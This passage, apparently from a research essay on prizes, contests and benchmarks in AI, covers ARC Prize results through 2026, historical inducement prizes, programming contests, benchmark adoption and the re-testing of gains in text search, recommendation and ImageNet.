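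Contests on these tasks let us compare small teams with large companies over six years. Entrants' programs run on Kaggle without internet access, so they can't call a company's model. Teams must publish their code to collect a prize. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

| Edition | Best prize entry | Commercial models at about the same time |
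|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2020 | About 20% | 0% (GPT-3) |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | 53.5% | 75.7% (preview of OpenAI's o3), or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | 24% | 31% (Gemini 3 Pro), or 54% with added software |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | 91.25% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | 72.56% | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) in the standard set-up, or 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) in a more generous one |

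Entrants and companies took slightly different hidden tests, so small gaps in the table mean little. For the first four years the entrants were well ahead of the companies. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that commercial models took from 2020 to 2024 to go from zero to 5 percent. In December 2024, a month after that year's contest had closed without a grand prize winner, OpenAI's o3 scored higher than all the entrants. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI had trained it partly on the benchmark's public tasks. The company had therefore paid some attention to ARC, but reasoning models were also improving at mathematics and programming at the time.

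The organisers released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. ARC Prize found that the version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released scored no more than 3 percent on it at the two settings that ran reliably. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part in that year's contest. The winner used test-time training, as the 2024 winner had. In this method, the program briefly retrains its network on each task's own examples before answering, usually after creating more of them by rotating the grids and swapping the colours.

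Money explains a good part of the gap between entrants and companies in 2025. The winning entry cost 20 cents a task, and Gemini 3 Pro cost 81 cents. The 54 percent result came from software that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. It cost $31 a task, about 150 times the winner's cost for a little over twice the score. These figures exclude the cost of building the systems, which was surely far higher for Google.

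Chollet and colleagues judged in January 2026 that reaching the 85 percent target was now mostly an engineering problem, but that reaching it cheaply still needed new scientific ideas. Cheap systems reached it within the year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent on the private tasks and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent. The gap between Chen and GPT-6.2 amounts to five or six tasks on a test of 120. Commercial models had passed 85 percent earlier, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2 percent in June.

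The contest had also grown, to 8,466 teams across the two 2026 competitions by Faisal's count, nearly six times the number in 2025. The change in prizes may have helped. In 2025 the largest award for the top score was $25,000, because nobody reached the 85 percent required for a larger one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) offered the top entrant $425,000 whatever the score. Contest theory predicts more effort when a prize is certain to be awarded, but entrants in 2026 also had much better free models to build on, and the two effects are hard to separate.

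ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games that have no stated rules or goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100 percent means finishing every level in no more moves than a human baseline set by first-time players. On the hidden games, the best commercial score verified by the organisers rose from 0.51 percent in March to 7.78 percent in July.

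By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard set-up in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and another that also preserves its internal reasoning between moves. The model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The organisers had picked these games because AI did badly at them, but they remained difficult for AI for only about six months.

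The best prize entry on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. The $700,000 grand prize, which requires a perfect score, remains unclaimed. Tufa Labs had also led at the halfway stage, using a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team credited its gains to better models and to letting the model see images of the game, and found that hand-made tools worsened the results. AI companies were supplying the entrants with models while also outscoring them.

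### Which explanations survive

| Challenge | Largest purse | Practice data | Gradual score | Workable method at launch | Work by large laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize | $100,000 | Little that programs could use in 1991 | No, only judges' rankings | No | None aimed at the prize |
| RoboCup | None | Unlimited in simulation, slow on real robots | Match results, under changing rules | Only for the early, easier rules | Little |
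| Angry Birds | Small | A program can practise by playing | Yes, game points | Not for expert play | Little |
| Arimaa Challenge | $10,000 | Games by strong players | Yes, player ratings | Yes, search borrowed from chess | None |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | $25,000 | Very little until 2019 | Yes, percentage correct | No | Much, from 2018 |
| ARC Prize | $700,000 | A few hundred public tasks | Yes, percentage correct | No | Much, from 2024 |

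The size of a prize explains very little about whether a contest was won. The Ing Prize in Go offered about a hundred times as much as the Arimaa prize, yet nobody won it, and language models solved the Winograd schemas after the prize was no longer offered. The ARC Prize is the best evidence that money helps, because more teams entered once a large award was certain. But commercial models, which could not win that award, improved over the same months.

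Whether a contest has a gradual score doesn't separate the cases well either. Programs in the Angry Birds contest made slow progress against the best players even though it has such a score. The Loebner Prize lacked one, but the researchers who eventually solved conversation measured how well a model predicts the next word, which registers tiny improvements. A gradual score may still be necessary, but it can come from outside the contest.

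Large laboratories were not necessary, since Wu won the Arimaa Challenge without one. In the other cases, they became interested at around the time a working method arrived. Companies took up Winograd schemas and ARC when their general models began to do well on such tasks, so we can't tell from these cases whether the companies' attention led to the method or followed from it. Arimaa is the only case here with a working method and no large laboratory, which suggests that the method mattered more, but it is a single small game with few human experts.

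The effects of data and method are also hard to separate, because a language model is useless without a vast amount of text. The Angry Birds contest suggests that practice data is not enough without a method that can learn from it. RNA prediction suggests that a method also needs enough data, since entrants in 2024 had methods that worked on proteins but too few measured RNA structures to train them on. Each point rests on one example, and the next good model could change either.

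## Experiments and statistical studies of prizes, contests and benchmarks

The history of a contest doesn't show what would have happened without it. Economists and sociologists have tried to address this by studying larger samples, in which the incentive was stronger in some years, or for some problems or entrants, than others. The most informative of these samples covers ploughs and reapers.

### A century of farm machinery prizes

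From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a yearly show with prizes for farm equipment. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched British patents with the records of 98 shows up to 1939, which list 15,032 competing inventions and 1,986 awards.

The Society published its list of prizes a year before each show. Its judges tested reapers on working farms and measured the force needed to pull each plough. They could withhold a prize if no machine was good enough. In 1877 the Society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind cut corn into sheaves. The judges turned down every entry, including one from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick, who won the medal a year later with an improved machine.

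The judges could also reward good inventions that nobody had asked for. The Society announced 205 silver medals in advance over the century but gave out 498. Whether a prize was announced in advance matters when measuring its effect, because only an announced prize can draw people to a stated target before the work begins. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2 was awarded after the work was done and so can't have set its target, though the hope of such recognition may encourage ambitious work in general. Such a prize may also draw other researchers to the topic later, but this is hard to measure because juries tend to honour topics that are already growing. Brunt and colleagues measured the response to the prizes in the published list.

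They divided the machinery into twelve categories and compared each category with itself over time, allowing for long-run trends and for changes that affected all categories. If a category attracted more entries or patents in years when the Society offered larger prizes for it, the prizes may have been the reason. But the Society may also have offered prizes where it could see inventions coming. The same selection effect makes AI contests hard to judge.

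An administrative rule solved much of this problem. By the mid-1850s the shows had more entrants than the judges could test, so the Society set up a three-year rotation. Prizes went to equipment for tillage and drainage one year, machines for growing and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops for market and feeding cattle in the third. From 1856 to 1872, the prize categories therefore depended on the year rather than the state of the technology. Inventions were unlikely to follow the same three-year cycle by coincidence.

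| Outcome | Change in the prizes on offer | All available years | Rotation years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | Prize money doubled | Up 7% | Up by somewhat more |
| Entries | One more gold medal | Up 53% | Up 144% |
| Patents | Prize money doubled | No detectable effect | Up by less than 1% |
| Patents | One more gold medal | No detectable effect | Up 12 to 16% |
| Patents that inventors paid to renew | One more gold medal | No detectable effect (1853–1880 only) | Up 23% |

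The size of the prizes had a weak effect on entries. If doubling the prize money brought 7 percent more entries, multiplying it by ten would have brought only about 26 percent more. Doubling the number of prizes while keeping their average value the same raised entries by 23 percent. On average, a cash prize was worth about a third of the price of one winning machine, so manufacturers evidently wanted the Society's approval, which they could advertise. Some resented the pressure to keep improving their machines. One complained in 1856 that somebody would always be trying to find an improvement, and "there is no knowing where will be the end to it".

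The evidence on patents is weaker. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues detected no effect of the prizes on the number of patents. The effects in the table appear only in the rotation years, and some of the medal estimates shrink or become uncertain after accounting for prize money. There is good reason to trust the rotation years most, but a result found in only one of the periods examined could more easily be due to chance. The Society announced only 16 gold medals during the century, so the gold medal estimates must rest on very few cases.

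Brunt and colleagues also tested whether the prizes only moved inventors from one kind of machine to another. Of the 705 people who entered during the rotation years, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those switched categories. Prizes had no measurable effect on the odds of switching. Gold medals also seem to have increased renewed patents by an estimated 36 percent among inventors who never entered the competitions. Inventors in general may have learned from the published list of prizes where farmers wanted improvements.

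This is some of the best evidence that a prize can add effort without taking it from elsewhere, but it has gaps. With only 95 switchers, the test could easily miss a moderate amount of diversion. It also covers only farm machinery, so if an engineer gave up textile machines to work on ploughs, that work would count as new effort. And some inventors may have held back finished work until their category's turn came, which would produce a burst of patents in the prize year without any extra invention. On the other hand, inventors patented fewer than one in five of the machines they entered, so patent counts miss much of what the prizes may have encouraged.

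*Prestige and Profit* reaches a less favourable conclusion about prizes. It examines several thousand inducement prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, and finds that inventors of commercially valuable things usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The two societies' different rules may explain the conflicting results. The Society of Arts at first refused to give prizes for patented inventions, so inventors had to choose, while the agricultural society let them have both. A prize seems more likely to attract serious inventors when they can win it on top of their commercial rewards. The AIMO Prize in mathematics forces a choice similar to the Society of Arts', since a company must share its model to claim the grand prize.

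### Contests for programmers

Software contests are easier to study because there are thousands of them, they last days or weeks, and a computer scores the entries. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) reports one that tested whether programmers who knew no biology could solve an immunology problem.

Immune cells build the gene for an antibody by joining pieces of DNA, one from each of several sets. The cell adds and deletes DNA letters at the joins, and mutations change others. Researchers who read the finished gene want to know which pieces it came from. The organisers restated this problem as a text puzzle without the biology. A program received a long string made of one piece from each of three lists, with errors, and had to name the three pieces. The organisers also prepared practice data, hidden test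 data and a score that combined accuracy with speed.

The contest offered $6,000 in prizes and ran for two weeks on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete. It drew 733 participants, of whom 122 submitted a program, and none was a computational biologist.

| Program | Pieces identified correctly | Time for a million sequences |
|---|---|---|
| MegaBLAST, a general-purpose tool from the US National Institutes of Health | 72% | 4 hours 20 minutes |
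| A program that one of the organisers had written for this task | 77% | 47 minutes |
| Best contest entries | 80% | As little as 16 seconds |

Eight entries reached 80 percent accuracy, close to the maximum possible because some sequences no longer contained enough information to identify every piece. Entrants reported spending an average of 22 hours each, or 2,684 hours in total, so the organisers paid about $2.24 an hour in prizes.

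A much smaller contest might have done nearly as well, since the large number of entrants mostly made a very good result more certain. Sixteen of the 122 programs were more accurate than the organisers' own. If only ten of the 122 programmers, chosen at random, had entered and written the same programs, there would have been about a three-in-four chance that at least one beat the organisers' program and about an even chance that at least one reached 80 percent.

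The contest had no control group, so it can't show that a prize was the best way to get the program. A single good programmer, hired for two weeks and given the same clear problem and test data, might also have made huge improvements, since MegaBLAST was not built for this task. The organisers themselves did the skilled work of turning a biological question into a puzzle with a score. Lakhani and colleagues disclosed that one of them worked for TopCoder, the contest company, and another was its paid consultant when they designed the contest.

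Comparing many contests gives better evidence on how the number of rivals affects entrants. Boudreau and colleagues studied 9,661 software contests and found that extra rivals helped only on uncertain problems. They also examined effort. According to an abstract of the work under a different title, *The Effects of Increasing Competition and Uncertainty on Incentives and Extreme-Value Outcomes*, additional rivals discouraged entrants of all skill levels.

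A weakness of such comparisons is that programmers usually choose which contests to enter. An interesting or easy problem may attract more entrants, and the problem itself could then explain the results. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* avoids this by using 755 contests with random assignment, involving 2,775 people. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. Perhaps a top programmer can win a small contest without much effort but has to work harder when a larger field includes somebody almost as good.

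The two studies therefore have conflicting results for the best entrants, and random assignment is a good reason to prefer the second. If its result also holds in AI research, a crowded benchmark would discourage most groups while pushing the leading laboratories to do more. That is far from certain, because the contests lasted for days or weeks and had clearly stated problems, while a laboratory can spend years on a benchmark without knowing whether any approach will work. Random assignment also shows only the effect of an additional rival, not what the same people would have produced without a contest.

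A public ranking can also have opposite effects on different entrants. Suppose the prize is $30,000 and another week of work would take $2,000 worth of an entrant's time. If she can't see the ranking and guesses that the week would raise her chance of winning by 10 percentage points, it is worth $3,000 to her and she continues. If a leaderboard shows that she is far behind, the gain may fall to 1 point, worth $300, and she will stop. If it shows that she is just behind the leader, the gain may be 30 points, worth $9,000, and she will work harder.

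Lemus and Marshall (2018), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, fitted a model of entrants' decisions to data from 55 Kaggle contests. They then used the model to estimate how the contests would have gone if the organisers had changed the information shown to entrants, the division of the prize money or the number of entrants allowed. Changing the information affected the outcomes most. Two contests with the same prize money and entrants may therefore produce quite different amounts of work if only one publishes its rankings.

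These estimates depend on the model's accuracy, since Kaggle did not run each contest twice. Lemus and Marshall added experiments with student competitions in a 2020 version of the study, which helps, although students may react differently from experienced competitors.

In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2023) later used a model and a randomised trial to test prizes that depend on how a contest unfolds. Most contests award all the money by final ranking, so somebody who falls behind early has little reason to continue. Lemus and Marshall found that tying prizes to events during the contest can significantly improve the outcome. Netflix's yearly progress prizes were a rough version of this idea.

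### Who sets the records, and on which tests

Researchers have studied the public record of scores on the big AI benchmarks, but nobody has run a randomised trial on them. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, collected about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks and linked each to the paper behind it. They grouped the researchers and institutions into communities based on more than shared authorship.

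Communities that included several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to improve the state of the art. The European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a summary of the study, adds that communities with a large technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook were also more likely to succeed.

The study can't establish that collaboration and persistence cause success. A group that is doing well has more reason to continue and will find it easier to attract partners. Persistent groups also have more chances to succeed. If every attempt had a 5 percent chance of setting a record, a group that made 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of setting at least one, even if it were no better than a group that tried once.

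The study also looked at how groups react to one another's results, and found that a new record was a turning point for many members of a community. This fits the idea that a leaderboard directs effort, because researchers who respond to a record must be paying attention to the ranking. The European Commission warns that careers and funding can come to depend on the most influential benchmarks. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply beyond the popular benchmarks they picked.

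Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered data on 1,688 benchmarks for image and language tasks and found that many did not come into wide use, so publishing a dataset with a score is not enough to focus a field. They also found that scores on a large share of the benchmarks quickly approached the maximum, and that gains often came in unexpected bursts. The bursts don't fit well with *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt's argument that researchers usually stop just above the old record, though both could be right about different tasks.

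Chance and convenience strongly influence which datasets researchers adopt. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes an early case from Bell Laboratories. Around 1960, an engineer named Highleyman and a colleague had 50 people write the alphabet and the ten digits, then converted the 1,800 characters to punch cards. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to post them to anyone who paid for the copying. He warned that his data were an "unintended, incomplete" standard and that a proper one would need more thought. Researchers used them anyway because they finally had a way to compare their methods.

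*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Bernard Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster, examined how machine-learning researchers use datasets. According to Orr and Kang, it found that over 70 percent of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from work on a different task. Researchers borrow datasets because new ones are expensive and because they need the same data to compare their results with earlier ones. A borrowed dataset may suit its new task badly, but the more people use it, the harder it is to replace.

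The choice of tests can also determine which method appears best, as the six different winners on SuperGLUE showed. Dehghani and colleagues found that the order below first place was even less stable. When they listed the top three or top five models for each of the 70 sets of four tasks, they got almost 60 different lists.

The usual practice of averaging scores also affects which model wins. A model that scores 80 on each of four tasks averages 80. A model that scores 95 on three of them and 30 on the fourth averages about 79 and loses, although it would be better for anyone who needs only those three. Averaging therefore favors models without serious weaknesses, whether or not users need such models. Dehghani and colleagues add that a new idea does better if it happens to combine well with the methods and tricks that are popular when it appears.

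This experiment clearly shows that rankings are fragile, but it is weaker evidence about the direction of research. Many of the ranked models were variants of the transformer, so choosing different tasks often only moved one variant ahead of another. To show that benchmarks led the field to miss a better method, one would also have to show that researchers abandoned a method because of its ranking and that it would have overtaken the winner with further work.

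### How AI came to depend on one family of methods

The sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that benchmarks created the conditions for deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to displace nearly every other method in AI. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who brought formal testing to AI, and counted the papers on each of five kinds of method among 90,000 published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018.

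In one account, AI began with rival schools that had no agreed way to settle their disputes. DARPA gave large grants to a few leading researchers and let them choose their own topics. Its managers sometimes judged the work by how confident a speaker seemed and how other researchers in the room reacted.

Two annual speech recognition contests, the first in 1987, settled a years-long debate about statistical models by scoring competing programs on the same measure. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". In the first contest, Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a program that relied on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model that learned from recordings. The statistical model won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved, and won easily the following year against a larger field.

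For the next 25 years, researchers used benchmarks while still working on a variety of methods, including decision trees, probabilistic networks, neural networks and support vector machines (programs that separate examples into classes by finding the widest gap between them). All were reasonably competitive. Some were easier to understand, while others needed fewer examples or came with mathematical guarantees. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could gain credit for learning from little data.

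In 2013, the year after AlexNet's success, the number of papers on deep learning began to rise sharply, while the numbers for the other methods stayed roughly flat. In a growing field, a method with a steady number of papers loses share even if nobody stops working on it. For example, if a method has 500 papers a year while the field grows from 2,500 to 10,000, its share falls from 20 to 5 percent.

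Koch and Peterson attribute part of the change to the incentives that benchmarks create. If a paper needs a new record to be accepted, the safest plan is to make a small change to the method that holds the current one. They also say that larger networks trained on more data reliably scored higher, which favoured companies that could afford both. A later version of the work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that benchmarks and large networks influenced each other. Large networks excelled at accuracy, which benchmarks rewarded, and because nobody could easily explain how the networks worked, reviewers found it harder to judge them by anything except their scores.

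If benchmarks alone caused researchers to converge on one method, they should have done so in the 1990s, but methods stayed varied for a long time. Koch and Peterson accept that fast graphics chips and huge datasets were also necessary. A simpler explanation, though, is that researchers switched to deep learning because it worked much better once the chips and data were available. The interviews and paper counts can't distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so would require a comparable field with the same chips and data but no benchmarks.

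The two explanations also lead to different conclusions about how benchmarks affected the pace of research. If researchers would have switched anyway, benchmarks at most made the switch faster by providing a result that nobody could ignore. If benchmarks pushed out methods that would have improved with more work, they may have slowed progress that accuracy scores don't measure, such as progress in building systems that people can understand. Koch and Peterson think that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because the field accepted outside goals and narrow tests, and that it explored less as a result.

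Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow the biological term "exaptation", for a trait that evolves for one purpose and later becomes important for another. For example, bones that once belonged to the jaw became part of the mammalian ear. Lotfi and colleagues argue that ideas behave in the same way and that benchmarks put them at a disadvantage, because an idea without a good score today may not survive until somebody finds a use for it.

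They give several examples:

- The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors that did not mention neural networks.
- Long short-term memory, a type of network for sequences such as speech, dates from 1997 and attracted little attention for about a decade while support vector machines did better on benchmarks. It later powered voice assistants.
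- Attention, a technique that lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, came from research on machine translation. It became the basis of the transformer, and DeepMind adapted it for AlphaFold 2.

They also note that an established method benefits from years of tuning and software, while a new one must match its score almost immediately. Neural networks for translation existed by 1997 but could not compete with statistical programs until the mid-2010s, when computers were faster and training methods were better.

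One reply is that the same concentration of effort produced AlphaFold, modern language models and most of the other advances that make people care about AI. Thousands of researchers working on similar networks could reuse each other's code, data and training tricks, which would have been much harder if they had been working on a dozen unrelated methods. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts that benchmarks must in some sense have worked if AI's progress is real, but calls this hindsight rather than a scientific lesson.

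Lotfi and colleagues do not dispute the success, but they answer that benchmarks only identified neural networks as the best method, since a few people had kept working on them through decades when the field preferred other methods. This is a fair point about where ideas come from, but it doesn't show that benchmarks did much harm. The chips and labelled data that AlexNet needed had existed for only three to six years when it won, so benchmarks probably delayed large neural networks by no more than that, unless the earlier neglect had also slowed the development of better training methods.

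The translation example also supports a more limited conclusion than Lotfi and colleagues draw from it. According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA promoted benchmarks for machine translation, so the attention mechanism came from a field that had them. The example is better evidence for having several communities with different tests than for having no tests.

All of these ideas eventually succeeded, so they can't show how many others were lost. Lotfi and colleagues compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will matter. The comparison is a reason to keep some variety, but it doesn't help determine how much progress the field should give up to preserve it. Lotfi and colleagues also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped widening, though they accept that the cost of computing and the influence of industry contributed too.

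Their argument is more convincing for questions that don't have an agreed answer. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who marks the test, but whether an AI system is safe, or acts in line with human values, depends on standards that people still disagree about. A benchmark for safety or alignment with human values may focus research on the first definition that becomes popular, and the success of image recognition benchmarks is no evidence that this definition will be right.

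Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they propose that conferences rank papers in more than one way, for example by novelty as well as by performance, and accept the best from each list. They would also use some randomness to choose among papers of nearly equal merit. These changes would be easy to try, and a conference that applied them to a random half of its submissions could later compare how useful the papers accepted from each half had been.

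### From more effort to faster progress

The farm machinery study allows a rough estimate of how much medals speed up progress. In the rotation years, a gold medal raised patents in its category by at least 12 percent in the year of the show. One such medal every third year would raise a category's patents by about 4 percent on average. If technical progress rises in proportion to patents, and inventors did not simply delay some of their work until the prize year, thirty years of progress would take about 14 months less with the medals.

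This is far less than the tenfold rise in useful research that makes a prize look so powerful in theory. The medals were a modest incentive, and a contest that persuades a rich company to enter could do far more. But the number of entries can be a misleading measure of a contest's effect. A gold medal more than doubled entries in the rotation years but increased patents by only 12 to 16 percent. This is partly because most agricultural patents came from people who did not enter, but many of the additional entries must also have added little. Organizers of AI contests usually advertise how many teams they attracted, but in the immunology contest five out of six participants never submitted a program.

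No one can yet make even a rough estimate of this kind for AI benchmarks. The studies of scores and papers record what researchers worked on and who did best, but they have no comparison group to show how quickly researchers would have made progress on the same tasks without a public score. A sponsor could create a comparison group by listing forty similar tasks, choosing twenty at random for prizes and testing progress on all forty. It would have to keep the scores for the other twenty secret, because publishing them would turn those tasks into benchmarks too.

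## Whether gains on benchmarks hold up when re-tested

Researchers can check whether gains on a benchmark are real by testing the same programs on new questions of the same kind. If a contest or dataset only taught entrants to answer its particular questions, their programs should do worse on the new ones. If the programs do equally well, the gains were real. This doesn't show that the benchmark caused them, because nobody can rerun the history of AI without its benchmarks.

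Suppose program A scores 90 on a public test and program B scores 85. If they score 80 and 75 on fresh questions, the public scores were inflated, but A is still better by the same margin. If they score 80 and 84, the ranking was wrong, and anyone who built on A chose the wrong method. If they score 90 and 85 again, they might still be equally useful for the job the test was meant to represent.

Inflated scores mainly distort traversal times, while false rankings do more damage to research.

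### Text search

Text search has one of the longest records of re-testing. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a recurring contest that the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, trace it to Charles Wayne, who had earlier set up DARPA's speech contests and asked Donna Harman of NIST to help build a large test collection. Researchers had been using collections of 12,000 documents at most. The first TREC had about 750,000, along with search requests, called topics, and judgments of which documents were relevant to each.

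The usual score is mean average precision. For each topic, a scorer goes down the program's ranked list and, at each relevant document, calculates the share of documents so far that are relevant. The average of these shares is the score for that topic. If only two documents are relevant and the program ranks them first and fourth, it gets (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. The final score is the average over all topics.

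TREC's organisers wrote new topics each year, so a higher score could just mean easier topics. To control for this, researchers at Cornell University ran each year's version of their program, SMART, on the tasks from all of the first seven years. Harman and Buckley (2009), who consider SMART representative of the field, report in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* that its effectiveness roughly doubled between 1992 and 1998. A search that had returned three good documents in the top ten now returned six. No version had an advantage from earlier practice on the newest topics, so memorised topics are unlikely to explain the rise.

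By 1998 results had levelled off. Many researchers had moved to newer tasks, such as searching the web or across languages. Harman and Buckley also blame the variety of the topics, because the remaining ideas improved results on some topics and worsened them on others.

Researchers nevertheless kept reporting improvements on the old collections. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues reviewed 108 papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Many claimed statistically significant gains, but the scores showed no upward trend. Even in 2008, many new results were below the median TREC entry from ten years earlier. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the 1998 collection, and only four of the results published after its release were better.

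Each paper could be accurate about its own experiment. Suppose one research group publishes a method that raises a weak program's score from 0.18 to 0.21, and the next group also starts from 0.18 and reaches 0.21 by another method. The literature then contains two significant improvements, but the best available score hasn't changed. In the full version of the study, *Improvements that don't add up* (2009), Armstrong and his co-authors say this lack of progress goes unnoticed because most researchers report only their own experiments.

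Later writers have often exaggerated this finding. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, point out that the best TREC entries usually used each topic's full description, while many papers used only its short title. Among title-only results, papers beat the best TREC score more than once on every collection, and regularly on some.

But Kharazmi and colleagues also confirmed that comparisons with weak programs are misleading. When they applied six newer techniques to 71 TREC entries of varying quality, a technique that improved a weak program did not reliably improve a strong one, and some of the strong programs got worse.

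Scores levelled off while TREC was still running, so the lack of a live contest doesn't fully explain the plateau. The field also still had room for improvement. In 2003, 28 people spent a summer examining why seven leading search programs failed, and they concluded that existing techniques could significantly improve results on well over half of the topics they studied. Armstrong and colleagues found continuing gains on a 2003 web-search task years after its contest, so a dataset can remain useful without a live contest, at least while the task is young.

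The live contest's clearer advantage was that it made entrants compete against their strongest rivals. Lin (2018) notes that in some neighbouring fields, researchers copy the best earlier results into the table in each new paper, which creates a leaderboard without an organiser. Search researchers, by contrast, often chose their own baselines.

### Old recommendation methods, properly tuned

The same weakness appeared in research on film recommendations. After the Netflix Prize ended, many researchers tested their methods on MovieLens 10M, a public set of ten million film ratings. From 2013 to 2017, the lowest published prediction error fell from 0.7815 to 0.7634, which looked like steady progress. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) then reran the older methods that the newer papers claimed to beat.

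| Method | Error in earlier papers | Error when carefully tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Basic matrix factorisation | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| The same, with the time of each rating and users' viewing histories | Not tested | 0.7485 |
| Best new method, 2017 | 0.7634 | Not rerun |

Bayesian matrix factorisation averages over many plausible sets of factors instead of settling on one. Researchers had listed it among the worst methods, but once tuned it matched the best. Adding two ideas from the Netflix Prize then reduced the error further, by about as much as four years of new methods had seemed to. The study by Rendle and colleagues shows that the published rankings were unreliable, but it does not prove that the old methods are better, because, as they acknowledge, the new ones might also improve with better tuning.

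Standard checks had not caught this. The papers used a public dataset, searched for good settings and reported small margins of error. One gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for its Bayesian result, but this only measures how much the score varies when the same poor set-up is rerun.

During the Netflix Prize, by contrast, entrants kept improving the basic method. An early published version had an error of 0.9094 on the leaderboard's ratings, and later teams reduced it to 0.8985 without changing the underlying model. Any reduction in error helped a contestant, whereas a researcher who gets a better result from an old method has little to publish. The contest's ranking of methods also held up on MovieLens.

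Koren was on the team that won the Netflix Prize and invented some of the methods that did well, so he had a reason to favour this conclusion. But anyone can repeat the experiments on the public data. The results in text search and recommendation suggest that a prize can make comparisons more honest, which is a different benefit from attracting more effort.

### Images and Kaggle contests

Neither of these cases tested whether researchers had overfitted a test set by using it too often. This was an obvious concern with ImageNet, because hundreds of papers reported scores on the same 50,000 pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at about the same time as the originals, and followed the original instructions for the workers who checked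 the labels. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories.

Every program's accuracy fell when re-tested, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet program dropped from 83 to 72 percent when only its first guess counted, and from 96 to 90 percent when any of its top five guesses could be correct. The top-five drop equalled about five years of progress.

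Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts:

- **sampling error**, because one set of pictures may be slightly harder by chance, which could explain only about one point here;
- **a difference in the source**, if the new pictures are systematically harder;
- **overfitting**, if researchers had fitted their programs to the old pictures.

Comparing old and new programs helps to separate the last two. Later programs came after more years of tuning on the same test, so overfitting should have made their scores drop further, but they dropped slightly less. AlexNet went from 56.5 to 44.0 percent and the top program from 82.9 to 72.2. The top program's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points on the old pictures to 28.2 on the new ones, and the order of the programs hardly changed.

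When the researchers picked only the easiest of their new pictures, accuracy returned almost to the original level, so the new pictures were probably just harder. Progress on ImageNet did carry over to new pictures, but the level of the scores depended heavily on how workers had selected the photographs. A claim that machines passed people in a particular year may therefore not hold up unless people also find the new pictures harder.

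Theory had suggested that much worse could happen. For example, an entrant could submit random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, see each score, and reverse all the answers in any submission that scored below half. Each submission would then be slightly better than chance on this test, but only by luck. A majority vote of 100 such submissions should score about 53 percent, and a vote of 1,000 about 60 percent, although both would score 50 percent on new questions.

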